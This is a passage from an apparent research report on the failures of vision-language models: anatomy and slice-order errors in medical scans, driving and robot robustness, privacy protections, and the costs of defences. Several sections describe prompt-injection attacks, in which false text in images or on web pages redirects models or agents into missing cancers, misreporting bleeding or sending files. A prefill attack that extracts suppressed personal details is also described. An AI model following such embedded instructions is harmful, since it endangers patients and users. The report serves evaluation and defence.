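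Reordering the slices can make a model's answers better or worse. When the researchers reordered the T2 slices, 83% of GPT-5.4's changed answers went from wrong to right. On the contrast scans, 64% of Gemini's changed answers went from right to wrong. Because gains and losses can cancel out, a model's average accuracy may look steady even when individual patients' diagnoses depend on the order in which software loads the slices.

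Reordering the slices also affected where the models placed the tumour. GPT-5.4 moved it to the other side of the brain in up to 20.5% of T2 cases, although no image had been mirrored. A surgeon who looks at the scan would notice this error, but someone who reads only the report might not.

In another test, Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, so that "unsure" was the right answer. On the contrast scans, MedGemma still named one of the two cancers in 76.1% of cases, Gemini in 58.9%, Qwen in 31.1% and GPT-5.4 in 26.7%. The rates were lower on T2 scans, from 1.1% for Qwen to 27.8% for MedGemma. If part of a scan failed to upload, some of these models would often return a diagnosis anyway.

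In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) found that wording matters just as much on simpler questions. They tested two general models, LLaVA and Gemma, and their medical versions, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on four tasks with 100 images each. In the pneumonia task, half of the chest X-rays showed the disease and the other half were normal.

MedGemma was right 56% of the time when the first option was "Pneumonia" and the second "No pneumonia", and 75% of the time when the options were reversed. Together with another score in the paper, which depends on how many of the sick patients the model found, these figures imply that MedGemma detected about 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with the first order and about 25 with the second. It correctly cleared all 50 healthy patients with both orders.

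LLaVA-Med was right exactly 50% of the time with all six wordings, even though its answers changed with the wording. Its scores imply that it called every patient healthy when it had to choose between the two options, and every patient ill when it answered any of the other four questions, whatever the X-ray showed.

Wording also affected whether a model answered. Gemma declined 1% of the time when "No pneumonia" was the first option, but 84% of the time when it was simply asked whether the image contained pneumonia. LLaVA declined in 72% of cases across the four diseases when it was not instructed to answer in one word.

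Medical training gave no consistent benefit. MedGemma did better than Gemma at recognising brain tumours, but LLaVA-Med did much worse than LLaVA. On skin cancer and breast tissue, most models did little better than guessing. These models have only 4 to 7 billion parameters, and a larger one may be less sensitive to wording. But a clinic might choose a small model so that it can use its own computers and keep patients' scans in the building.

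### Unusual bodies

Most people have two separate kidneys, but in about one person in 500 they are joined at the bottom, a condition called horseshoe kidney. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 medical images of such rare anatomy and matched them with 100 images of typical anatomy. They asked 25 models simple questions about the images, such as how many kidneys or fingers an image showed.

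| Who answered | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5, the best model on rare anatomy | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |

The models mostly answered as if the body were typical. They counted two kidneys in 96% of cases where the patient had a single fused kidney, and five fingers in 74% of cases where there were more. The images were unaltered, like the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. The models relied more on what they had learned about typical bodies than on what the images showed.

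Nothing that Mayer and colleagues tried solved the problem:

- The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, was right on 25.0% of the rare images, and the largest, with 235 billion, on 25.9%.
- Telling the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of those tested, but lowered it by 6 points for one.
- Letting three leading models reason for longer changed their accuracy on rare anatomy by 4 points at most.
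- When leading models could answer "unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the rare images.

These failures would barely lower a model's score on an ordinary accuracy test. If a hospital tested a model on a representative sample of 10,000 patients, about 20 of them would have a horseshoe kidney. A model that got all 20 wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Almost all the errors affect patients with unusual anatomy, for whom a wrong description could change how an operation is planned. The students' results suggest that a doctor would usually spot the mistake if they looked at the image as well as the model's answer.

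### False text in medical images

The studies above concern accidents and worst cases in routine processing. Two others tested embedded-text attacks, in which an attacker adds false text to the image.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They made 594 attacks on four commercial models to try to make each model report that the tissue looked healthy. The figures combine attacks through images with attacks through the typed request.

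| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of the cancers even without an attack, although the researchers had chosen images that showed the disease clearly. Eighteen cases are too few for precise rates, and these models date from 2024. Every image showed a cancer, so the study couldn't measure false alarms.

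Clusmann and colleagues tried two defences: an instruction to behave ethically and a second copy of the model that checked the first one's answer. These failed for three of the models, even when combined. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attacks' success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Surgery gives doctors less time to correct a mistake. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short video clips from operations and bowel examinations. The questions included whether there was bleeding, whether a sponge was still inside the patient, and whether a polyp was visible. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks when false text appeared briefly or throughout the clip.

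| Model | No attack | Brief false text | False text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% |

Many of these questions have only two possible answers, and the text always stated the wrong one, so a model that relied on the text would do worse than random guessing. Three of the four models scored below chance when the text stayed on screen.

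The attacks caused both missed bleeding and false alarms. False text saying there was no bleeding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection of real bleeding from 100% to 77%, and Qwen's from 100% to 42%. When the text claimed bleeding that wasn't there, Qwen's accuracy on clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. Missed bleeding could delay treatment, and a false alarm could lead the surgeon to search for a wound that doesn't exist. Each of these figures comes from ten clips, each shown three times.

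Asking the models to reason step by step about the colour, flow, source and amount of blood had mixed effects. When the models were under attack, this raised Qwen's detection of bleeding from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The false text also made the intermediate steps less accurate, so the models were partly reasoning from a wrong description of the video. McDonald and colleagues saw the same with the weevil's snout.

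Surgeons watch the video themselves and may see the bleeding whatever the model reports. Zhang and colleagues argue that human oversight is not enough because staff could easily overlook text that resembles part of the normal display. They didn't test whether staff would overlook it. Less conspicuous text was also less effective against most of the models, although o4-mini-high did as badly with one such version as with the more conspicuous text.

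Hospitals receive images from outside practices, and many would send them on to an AI company for analysis. Clusmann and colleagues point out that an attacker could interfere at several of these steps. The transfers also expose private health data, so a hospital that makes fewer transfers lowers both risks.

Both studies simulated their attacks, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how common such attacks are or what damage they do. None of the medical studies here followed patients whose treatment depended on a model or documented harm to anyone, but they give good reasons to test a model before using it.

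### Driving

Carmakers are interested in vision-language models because the models can describe and reason about unfamiliar traffic scenes. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models answer questions about road scenes when the camera image is poor. Two of the authors work at Mercedes-Benz. The table shows the models' accuracy on 1,117 questions about street scenes in Boston and Singapore, such as how many vehicles of a certain kind are visible. DriveFusionQA and Alpamayo were made for driving.

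| Model | Original | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens partly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |

Glare caused the largest drop in accuracy for the three general models. DriveFusionQA didn't lose any accuracy, but its accuracy was the lowest to begin with. Even the best model got half of the questions about the original images wrong, which is a bigger problem for a car than the further loss from a dirty lens.

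On questions from French driving theory tests, no model lost more than 2.2 points under any of the four conditions. Models may be able to answer some of these questions from knowledge of the traffic rules alone, so a poor image matters less. A carmaker that tested only on such questions could wrongly conclude that glare is harmless.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to when they were wrong. For Qwen, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 points on the original street scenes to 63.4 points under glare. Accuracy fell by nearly as much as the gap grew, so Qwen was wrong much more often but about as confident as before. A car that handed control to the driver whenever the model was unsure would rarely have done so in this test.

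Mammen and colleagues tested only the models' answers to questions. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), the models controlled a car in a simulator, where each wrong turn affects what the model sees next. Corrupting the text the models received could make them crash, drive in the wrong lane or leave the road. Alpamayo 1.5 resisted the attacks better than the other models, but it often left the road without any attack, so it is hard to tell how much the attacks worsened its driving.

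In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to attack models that controlled drones and vehicles. They report that the signs worked better than earlier attacks, including on a real robotic vehicle. The test on that vehicle is closer to real driving than a simulation, but it is still an experiment.

Such errors would endanger passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. A person behind the wheel can see glare or an odd sign but not how the model interprets it, and may have only a second or two to react. In a car without a driver, there may be nobody to notice the error. The evidence in these studies comes from question sets, simulators and experimental vehicles, not from accidents on public roads.

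### Robots

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements instead of text. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies these tasks, for example by moving the camera, changing the lighting or rewording the instruction. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position reduced success from 95% to below 30%.

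Rewording the instructions made little difference, but further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. A robot that has learned one routine for a familiar scene can pass the rewording test without understanding the request, and it would presumably carry out the same routine if asked for something else.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) applied similar changes to six open models. On average, they succeeded 58.3% of the time when the camera moved and 60.4% when the robot itself was different, while changes in lighting had little effect. Moving the camera is harder on the models because it changes how positions in the picture match the positions the arm must reach. As with Gemini on medical questions, the model with the best score on the clean test wasn't the most robust. OpenPI was the most robust, averaging 85.3% over all the changes, although several others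 beat it under the original conditions.

Moving the camera also causes failures on physical robots. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a robot with its camera in a position not used in training. On the hardest task, with headphones and a stand, the robot succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts after ordinary training and in 14 after training with a new method that teaches it to make the same movements whatever the viewpoint. With the new method, it succeeded every time on an easier task with a laptop lid.

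When a robot fails at a task in a laboratory, the failure is easy to see and does little damage. In a factory or a home, the owner would pay for broken goods and people nearby could be hurt. A worker who knocks the camera out of place might not connect this with the robot's later mistakes.

### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that operates a computer can usually open whatever its user can, including email, files and accounts. An embedded-text attack can therefore make the agent take an action, such as sending a private file to a stranger, and not just give a wrong answer.

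*Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) tested attacks that hide a harmful goal within an ordinary task. Averaged over the models tested, the attacks succeeded 63.2% of the time when they aimed to make the agent download something and 61.2% when they aimed to make it send something, but only 31.2% when they aimed to make it publish a post.

The rate for posts was low because publishing one takes several steps, and weaker models often failed to complete them. The low rate therefore isn't a sign of safety. The newest and strongest models most often did what the attacker wanted, except for GPT-5.1, which was highly capable but almost never published the post. Better agents will be easier to misuse in this way unless developers also train them to resist.

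Defences can look much better on one test than on another. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) began with a test on 234 pages with pop-up windows, taken from an older benchmark. The agent saw one screenshot of each page, and the test measured how often its first click followed the false instructions on the page.

| Defence | First clicks that followed the pop-up |
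|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| De-Action | 7.3% |
| SnapGuard | 5.1% |
| WARD, smaller version | 0.9% |
| WARD, larger version | 0.0% |

On the study's own attack pages, agents with these defences still did what the attacker wanted about 92% of the time. The defences had evidently become good at stopping obvious pop-ups but not other kinds of false instruction. A company that relied on the older benchmark would think it had almost solved the problem.

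A click doesn't always lead to harm. In some of the older tests, the agent submitted the attacker's form in at least 53 of 54 runs but almost never finished deleting or editing the files as instructed. Studies that count attempts can therefore report much higher rates than studies that count completed actions. But downloading a file may take only one click, which leaves the user no time to intervene.

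If an agent sends out or deletes a file by mistake, the user and anyone else whose details are in the file bear the loss. A user who watches every step could notice the mistake, but people use agents so that they don't have to watch. These attack rates come from test pages, not real accounts. OpenAI's agents did leak ChatGPT users' pictures, but because of poor control over stored data, not false text on a screen.

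## What privacy protection costs, and where it conflicts with robustness

Protecting privacy can also make a model less accurate. Blurring faces in the training images reduces accuracy very little, but a mathematical limit on what a model learns from each picture can cut it by more than half. Some of the protections that reduce accuracy less are also weak. In one study, two models trained not to disclose personal details revealed 80% and 94% of them once the researchers supplied the first words of the answer. Some ways of making models robust may also put privacy at risk.

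### Filtering and blurring the training images

Developers can blur or remove personal pictures before training. Gadre and colleagues found that blurring the faces in CommonPool had little effect on the models they trained. However, most standard tests cover objects and scenes, which a model can learn to recognise without seeing sharp faces. The loss may be greater for a model that has to describe people's expressions. Blurring also gives only limited protection, because it misses some faces, leaves the names in captions untouched and doesn't reliably stop models from revealing identities.

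Removing whole pictures protects people better, but its effect on performance is less clear. Gadre and colleagues trained their best model on only about a ninth of the pool, but they filtered for quality. A privacy filter may remove good training examples, such as scanned résumés. Models learn to read from pictures that contain text. A filter that discarded every legible page would remove menus, timetables and blank forms along with passports and medical letters, and a model trained on the rest might read less well.

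### Differential privacy

Differential privacy lets developers keep personal pictures in the training data while limiting how much any one picture can change the trained model. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (Sander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 233 million image-text pairs from the web.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra pair, such as a photo of somebody's passport with its caption. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible trained models,

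P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

whichever of the two datasets has the extra pair. Researchers use the letter ε here too, but this privacy parameter has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. A small ε means that training is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without the passport. The other parameter, δ, is a very small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

Suppose an attacker uses the trained model to try to find out whether the passport was in the training data (membership inference). Without the model, they have an even chance of guessing correctly. If δ is negligible, the model can raise this chance to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

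| Privacy parameter ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Sander and colleagues used ε = 8 and describe this as strict, although in theory it guarantees very little protection. Real attacks are much less effective than the theory allows, and they cite evidence that even models trained with ε = 100 can resist such attacks.

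The limit applies to each pair separately. If the data contains ten copies of the passport, the guarantee for the passport weakens from ε = 8 to ε = 80. This matters for web data, which often contains several copies of the same picture.

The usual training method is called DP-SGD. *StraightDP* (2026), a paper on private image generation, describes its two main parts, clipping and noise. Each training step works as follows:

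1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient g, a list of numbers used to adjust the model's parameters so that the loss on that example falls.
3. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and adjust the model using the result.

The formula for step 3 is

clip(g) = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

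With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. No picture, however unusual, can therefore contribute more than C to the sum.

The noise then obscures that contribution. In Sander and colleagues' training, its standard deviation in any one direction was 0.728 × C, or almost three-quarters of the most that one picture could add. But each batch contained about 1.3 million pairs, and when many of them push the model in the same direction, their sum is far larger than the noise. The model can therefore learn what dogs look like from many pictures while retaining very little about a single picture of a passport.

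Privacy protection can severely reduce accuracy. With ε = 8, the best classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet reached 39.2%, compared with 88% or more without privacy. Sander and colleagues reduced this loss by using much more data, since a privately trained model can learn only a little from each example. They trained a model to write captions and then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings from its image encoder. The classifier reached 65.8% on ImageNet, up from 56.5% for the best earlier method with the same data and the same ε.

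That is still well below the 76.2% that CLIP reached without any labelled ImageNet examples, although CLIP had more training data. The privacy guarantee also covers only the web data, because the researchers trained the final classifier on ImageNet without differential privacy. The loss was smaller on a test of whether models understand how the things in a picture relate to one another, where the private captioning model came close to a non-private one.

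Part of the improvement came from first training the model on artificial images of textures, which contain no personal data. This raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points compared with starting from random parameters.

The method also needs a lot of computation because it handles each example's gradient separately. A simple implementation would have taken about 61 days on 128 graphics processors. Sander and colleagues reduced the computation needed to train their largest model almost fivefold.

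DP-SGD can't be applied directly to contrastive learning, the method used to train CLIP. DP-SGD clips the contribution of each image-caption pair, but CLIP's loss compares each image with every caption in the batch, so it doesn't split into a separate term for each pair. A captioning loss does, which is why Sander and colleagues chose captioning. Other work, such as *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026), addresses private contrastive training.

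Differential privacy covers only the training that developers apply it to. If they attach an image encoder trained with differential privacy to an ordinary language model, the language model may still reveal names from its own training data. The combined model can also read a card number in a photo that a user uploads.

### Suppressing private details in a trained model

To stop a chat model from reading out such details, developers can modify it after training. In *Defeating Cerberus*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a pattern inside the language model that corresponds to private information. They gave it texts with and without personal details, told it which kind each one was, and recorded the numbers inside its layers. They then calculated the main direction v in which the two sets of numbers differed, and shifted the weights W of some later layers along it:

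W_new = W + c × v

The model still discloses personal details if the strength c is too low, and it refuses harmless requests or produces nonsense if c is too high. The table compares this method with a protective system prompt. All three models use the same design, LLaVA-NeXT, with different language models.

| Language model | Protection | Refused: tables of personal details | Refused: details beside a face | Refused: harmless questions |
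|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | System prompt | 0% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Shifted weights | 100% | 95.4% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | System prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Shifted weights | 90.9% | 84.5% | 0.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | System prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | Shifted weights | 100% | 89.2% | 0% |

The system prompt had little effect on Mistral and made both Vicuna models refuse everything. Shifting the weights made the models refuse private material 93.3% of the time on average. On real scanned documents without personal details, they wrongly refused 0.5% to 6.5% of requests. The method needs no retraining and doesn't slow the model down.

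However, Zhang and colleagues counted any answer that contained typical refusal phrases or was nonsense as a refusal, so the 93.3% may include broken answers. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for how often the Vicuna-7B version refused to read out email addresses, 35% and 79.1%.

A model that refuses to disclose information may still have it. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Suppression*, fine-tuned two open models not to disclose invented personal details printed beside faces. They then gave each fine-tuned model the first few words of the answer the original model would have given and let it complete the answer. The table shows the share of personal details each model disclosed.

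| Protection | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, normal answer | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, completion | Qwen2.5-VL, normal answer | Qwen2.5-VL, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 79.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 80.0% | 0% | 94.0% |
| Neural Gate (changes selected neurons) | 0% | 72.9% | 0% | 53.8% |
| VIPE | 0% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning had made a safe answer more likely, but the models could still extract personal details from images. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed how the models represented the image until the last few layers. At layer 30 of the 36 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's language model, they swapped in image information from a copy of the picture without the personal details. The model still disclosed about 60% of those details, so it must have picked them up in earlier layers.

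Their own method, VIPE, is meant to stop the model from perceiving personal details at all. It compares the model's internal numbers for two versions of a picture, one with the details and one without, then trains the model to reduce the difference. Removing the whole difference would damage the model's ability to read harmless text, so VIPE leaves alone any part that points in the same direction as the numbers for a harmless picture with text. For example, if the difference is (3, 4) and the harmless direction is (1, 0), VIPE keeps the 3 and reduces the 4.

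VIPE was less effective on a different set of private images. In the completion test, the protected LLaVA and Qwen models disclosed 6.5% and 8.7% of the details, compared with 67% and 82% without protection. On OCRBench v2, a test of reading text in images, LLaVA's score fell from 0.329 to 0.301, while Qwen's was almost unchanged.

Cao and colleagues also tried three methods that make a model forget by training it away from its original answers. These lowered the OCRBench scores much further, to between 0.100 and 0.279, although models trained with some of them leaked less on unfamiliar pictures. One method, MMUnlearner, reduced Qwen's leakage to 0.1%.

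OCRBench probably understates how much VIPE reduces a model's usefulness, because some users, such as blind people with a letter to read, need the personal details. A model that has lost the ability to provide those details can't make exceptions for these users, as a model that merely refuses could. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the completion test on their method, so the models they modified may still disclose details under that test.

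### Detecting private pictures

Software can also check whether a picture is private before anyone shares it or sends it to a chat model. A classifier built for this task can be more accurate than a much larger vision-language model. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) compares three open chat models with one such classifier, S2P, which relates privacy to the type of scene in a picture. The table shows results for S2P and the two better chat models on two sets of pictures labelled private or public.

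| Detector | Parameters | Test set | Accuracy | Private pictures found | Public pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2P | 24 million | IPD | 83.1% | 72.4% | 11.6% |
| LLaVA | 13 billion | IPD | 71.5% | 70.5% | 27.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2 billion | IPD | 72.9% | 31.7% | 6.6% |
| S2P | 24 million | PrivacyAlert | 81.5% | 63.1% | 12.3% |
| LLaVA | 13 billion | PrivacyAlert | 65.4% | 89.3% | 42.6% |
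| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2 billion | PrivacyAlert | 78.7% | 42.9% | 9.3% |

S2P took about 9 milliseconds per picture, while LLaVA took half a second on a much more powerful graphics processor. A model as small as S2P could probably run on a phone, so the owner could check a picture without sending it anywhere.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the pictures are public. Labelling every PrivacyAlert picture public would be right 75% of the time, more often than LLaVA, but would miss every private picture. LLaVA found far more of the private pictures in that set than S2P did, so it may suit someone who cares more about missing private pictures than about false alarms.

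False alarms become a bigger problem when private pictures are rare. Suppose 1% of a million pictures are private and S2P performs as it did on IPD. It would find about 7,200 of the 10,000 private pictures, but it would also flag about 114,000 public ones. Someone checking their own photos would soon ignore warnings that are wrong 94% of the time. A developer filtering training data could more easily accept losing those public pictures, but about 2,800 private ones would remain in the data.

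S2P was also less robust than LLaVA. Its performance fell on very dark pictures and under heavy noise, while LLaVA's was steadier. When distortion changed LLaVA's answer, the model usually misclassified a public picture as private, which is the safer mistake.

The chat models' results also depend heavily on how the user asks. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed pictures and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. On one dataset, adding a list of privacy categories to the question raised Llama 3.2's score from 61.5 to 78.5 but lowered DeepSeek-VL's from 75.7 to 39.4. Fine-tuning Llama for the task, without the list, raised its score only to 65.8. None of the chat models in these two studies has more than 13 billion parameters, so larger and newer ones may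 do better.

### More data for robustness, more personal pictures

Robust training needs more examples than ordinary training, and the web is a cheap source of them. Raghunathan and colleagues, for example, added 500,000 images. The audit's rates suggest that in a random sample of that size from CommonPool, with the default blurring, about 4,300 images would still show a real face and six or seven would be résumés of people whom a stranger could identify.

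In research on hardening CLIP, AdvFLYP has already trained on captioned web images instead of ImageNet. Both datasets include photographs of people, but web captions can also name them.

Good evidence shows that more data can improve robustness and that scraped data include personal pictures, but the conclusion that robust models therefore leak more is only an inference. CLIP had learned from 400 million web images before anyone made it more robust, so the million that AdvFLYP added may make little difference to how much it leaks. Developers can also look for extra images that don't show people.

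Differential privacy needs more data too. A developer who wanted both protections might have to collect even more pictures, although differential privacy would limit what the model could retain from each.

### Robust models and membership inference

Adversarial training can make it easier to work out which images a model was trained on. Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that adversarially trained image classifiers were more vulnerable to this kind of attack, called membership inference, than ordinary ones. A likely reason is that these classifiers resist adversarial attacks much better on their training images than on new ones.

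Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much this difference can reveal. Suppose half the images in a set come from the training data, and someone guesses that an image was used in training whenever the model labels it correctly.

| Model | Images | Correct on training images | Correct on new images | Correct guesses about membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | at most 100% | 93.8% | at most 53% |
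| Adversarially trained | Unaltered | 99.8% | 83.5% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Attacked | about 93% | 43.5% | about 75% |

In the last row, the guess is right for 93% of the training images and for the 56.5% of new images that the model gets wrong, an average of about 75%. This method is crude, and one that also used the model's confidence might do better on any of these models.

Researchers have demonstrated the conflict between privacy and robustness in image classifiers, but we can only infer that it extends to vision-language models. FARE trains on ImageNet for only two passes, so the encoder has little opportunity to memorise individual pictures. However, Nie and colleagues attribute part of FARE's loss of accuracy to overfitting to ImageNet, and overfitting makes membership inference easier.

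How much harm this does depends on the training data. ImageNet is public, so learning that a picture belongs to it reveals very little. But if a cancer clinic hardened a model on its own scans, showing that someone's scan was among them would reveal that the person had been a patient there. The clinic could limit this risk with differential privacy, but the model would probably lose more accuracy.

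### Altering photos so that models misread them

Some privacy tools exploit the models' fragility. The owner alters a photo before posting it so that people can still identify what it shows but a model can't. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to hide one region of a picture. It searches for pixel changes that make the vision encoder give little weight to the patches in that region, so that less information about them reaches the encoder's later layers.

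After VIP altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models had originally detected the chosen object, LLaVA detected it in only 1.7% of them, BLIP-2 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%. The changes had no size limit and were sometimes visible in plain areas such as sky. With a limit of 20/255, BLIP-2 still detected 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%. VIP needs access to the vision encoder and takes one to four minutes per picture. The test used ordinary objects, so it doesn't show how well VIP would hide an address or a card number.

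Adversarial training is meant to remove the weakness that VIP depends on. Malik and colleagues found that an attack changed the image features from an adversarially trained encoder far less than those from a standard one. VIP would therefore probably hide less from a model with such an encoder. This conflict is also an inference, because Brachemi Meftah and colleagues didn't test VIP on an adversarially trained model. VIP doesn't limit the size of its changes to an image, so they may be larger than those the encoder has been trained to resist. But a posted photo can stay online for years, and its owner can't update every copy when a more robust model appears.

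*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong et al., 2026) avoids this problem by changing the visible clues to where a photo was taken. OpenAI's o3 lists the clues, which are then ranked to favour those that are small and informative. An image editor makes three versions of the photo: one with the top clue removed, one with it replaced and one with a misleading clue added. The program keeps the version that moves o3's guess at the location furthest from its original guess.

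The table compares GeoCloak with a method that changes pixels across the whole image by up to 16/255. It shows how often two models named the right city for photos like those on social media, and how often 20 volunteers judged the pictures natural.

| Measure | Original photo | Pixel changes | GeoCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 named the right city | 32.2% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city | 44.6% | 10.3% | 11.8% |
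| People judged the picture natural | 98.1% | 2.4% | 85.4% |

The two methods protected the location about equally well, but the pixel changes made nearly every picture look unnatural. Blurring the main clue lowered o3's accuracy at naming the city only from 28.6% to 24.0%, whereas GeoCloak lowered it to 9.4%. Xu and colleagues observed that a model can use other clues when one disappears. Adding a false clue therefore worked better (13.2% accuracy) than removing a real one (22.1%).

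Robust training would probably not defeat GeoCloak, because a model that reads a false street sign correctly is still misled. However, the edited photo is no longer accurate, which may not matter for a holiday snapshot but would for a picture that a journalist or a court might rely on. GeoCloak also needs three image edits of about 25 seconds each and five or six queries to o3, so the owner has to share the photo with OpenAI before its location can be hidden from strangers.

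## How developers can choose safeguards

Developers choosing between a standard model and a robust one need to estimate what share of incoming images attackers will have altered. The robust model is more accurate only on altered images and less accurate on ordinary ones, so it makes more mistakes overall if attacks are rare. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and control which images it receives, what it can do with them and which of its answers people act on.

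### The break-even share of attacks

Let q be the share of images that an attacker has altered. A model's overall accuracy is then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

The two models do equally well when the robust model's loss on ordinary images equals its gain on attacked ones:

(1 − q) × clean loss = q × robust gain

Solving for q gives the break-even share:

q = clean loss / (clean loss + robust gain)

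Suppose the standard model has 75% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and the robust model has 65% and 40% respectively. The clean loss is 10 points and the robust gain is 40, so the break-even share of altered images is 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%. If an attacker alters 200 of 1,000 images, both models get 600 right. If the attacker alters only 50, the standard model gets about 713 right and the robust one about 638.

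*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) puts the break-even share at about 17% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The figure for LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder happens to be about the same. Samsinger and colleagues think attackers may control as little as 1% of the images in practice.

These figures treat all errors as equally costly. If an error on an attacked image costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the formula becomes

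q = clean loss / (clean loss + k × robust gain)

| Cost of an attacked error, compared with an ordinary one | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| 10 times | 2.4% |
| 100 times | 0.25% |

The choice therefore depends heavily on k, which developers have to estimate for their own product. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the example of a model that approves loans. If it approves the wrong person by accident, that person may repay the money or a court may compel them to. A fraudster who tricked the model may already have moved the money to a country that won't help recover it.

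Raff and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy a developer can give up for robustness. They assume that the standard model is 95% accurate, an attacker alters 1% of the inputs, and all errors are equally bad. They also assume that attacks always fool the standard model and never fool the robust one. The robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a loss of less than one point. If it got only half of the attacked images right, it could lose only about 0.5 points. By comparison, FARE lowered LLaVA's performance by about 6 points.

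They also estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation. Adversarial fine-tuning of an existing encoder takes far less, so for vision-language models computation is less of an obstacle than the loss of accuracy. They recommend that most companies use other safeguards instead of building robust models.

### Why the calculation can mislead

The formula treats the share of attacks as fixed, but attackers respond to the developer's choice. In Samsinger and colleagues' analysis, an attack is worthwhile if

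success rate > (cost of an attack + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure)

Suppose an attack costs €1, success brings €100 and failure has no penalty. Attacking is profitable if more than 1% of attempts succeed, so a robust model would not deter attackers if 60% of attacks on it still succeeded. With a €200 penalty for each failed attack, attacking is profitable only if more than 67% of attempts succeed, so attackers would target the standard model but not the robust one.

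In that case, a developer who installed the robust model would see the attacks stop. If they put the new attack rate of zero into the formula, they would conclude that the standard model was better, switch back, and see the attacks resume. A low attack rate is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary, because the safeguard may be keeping it low.

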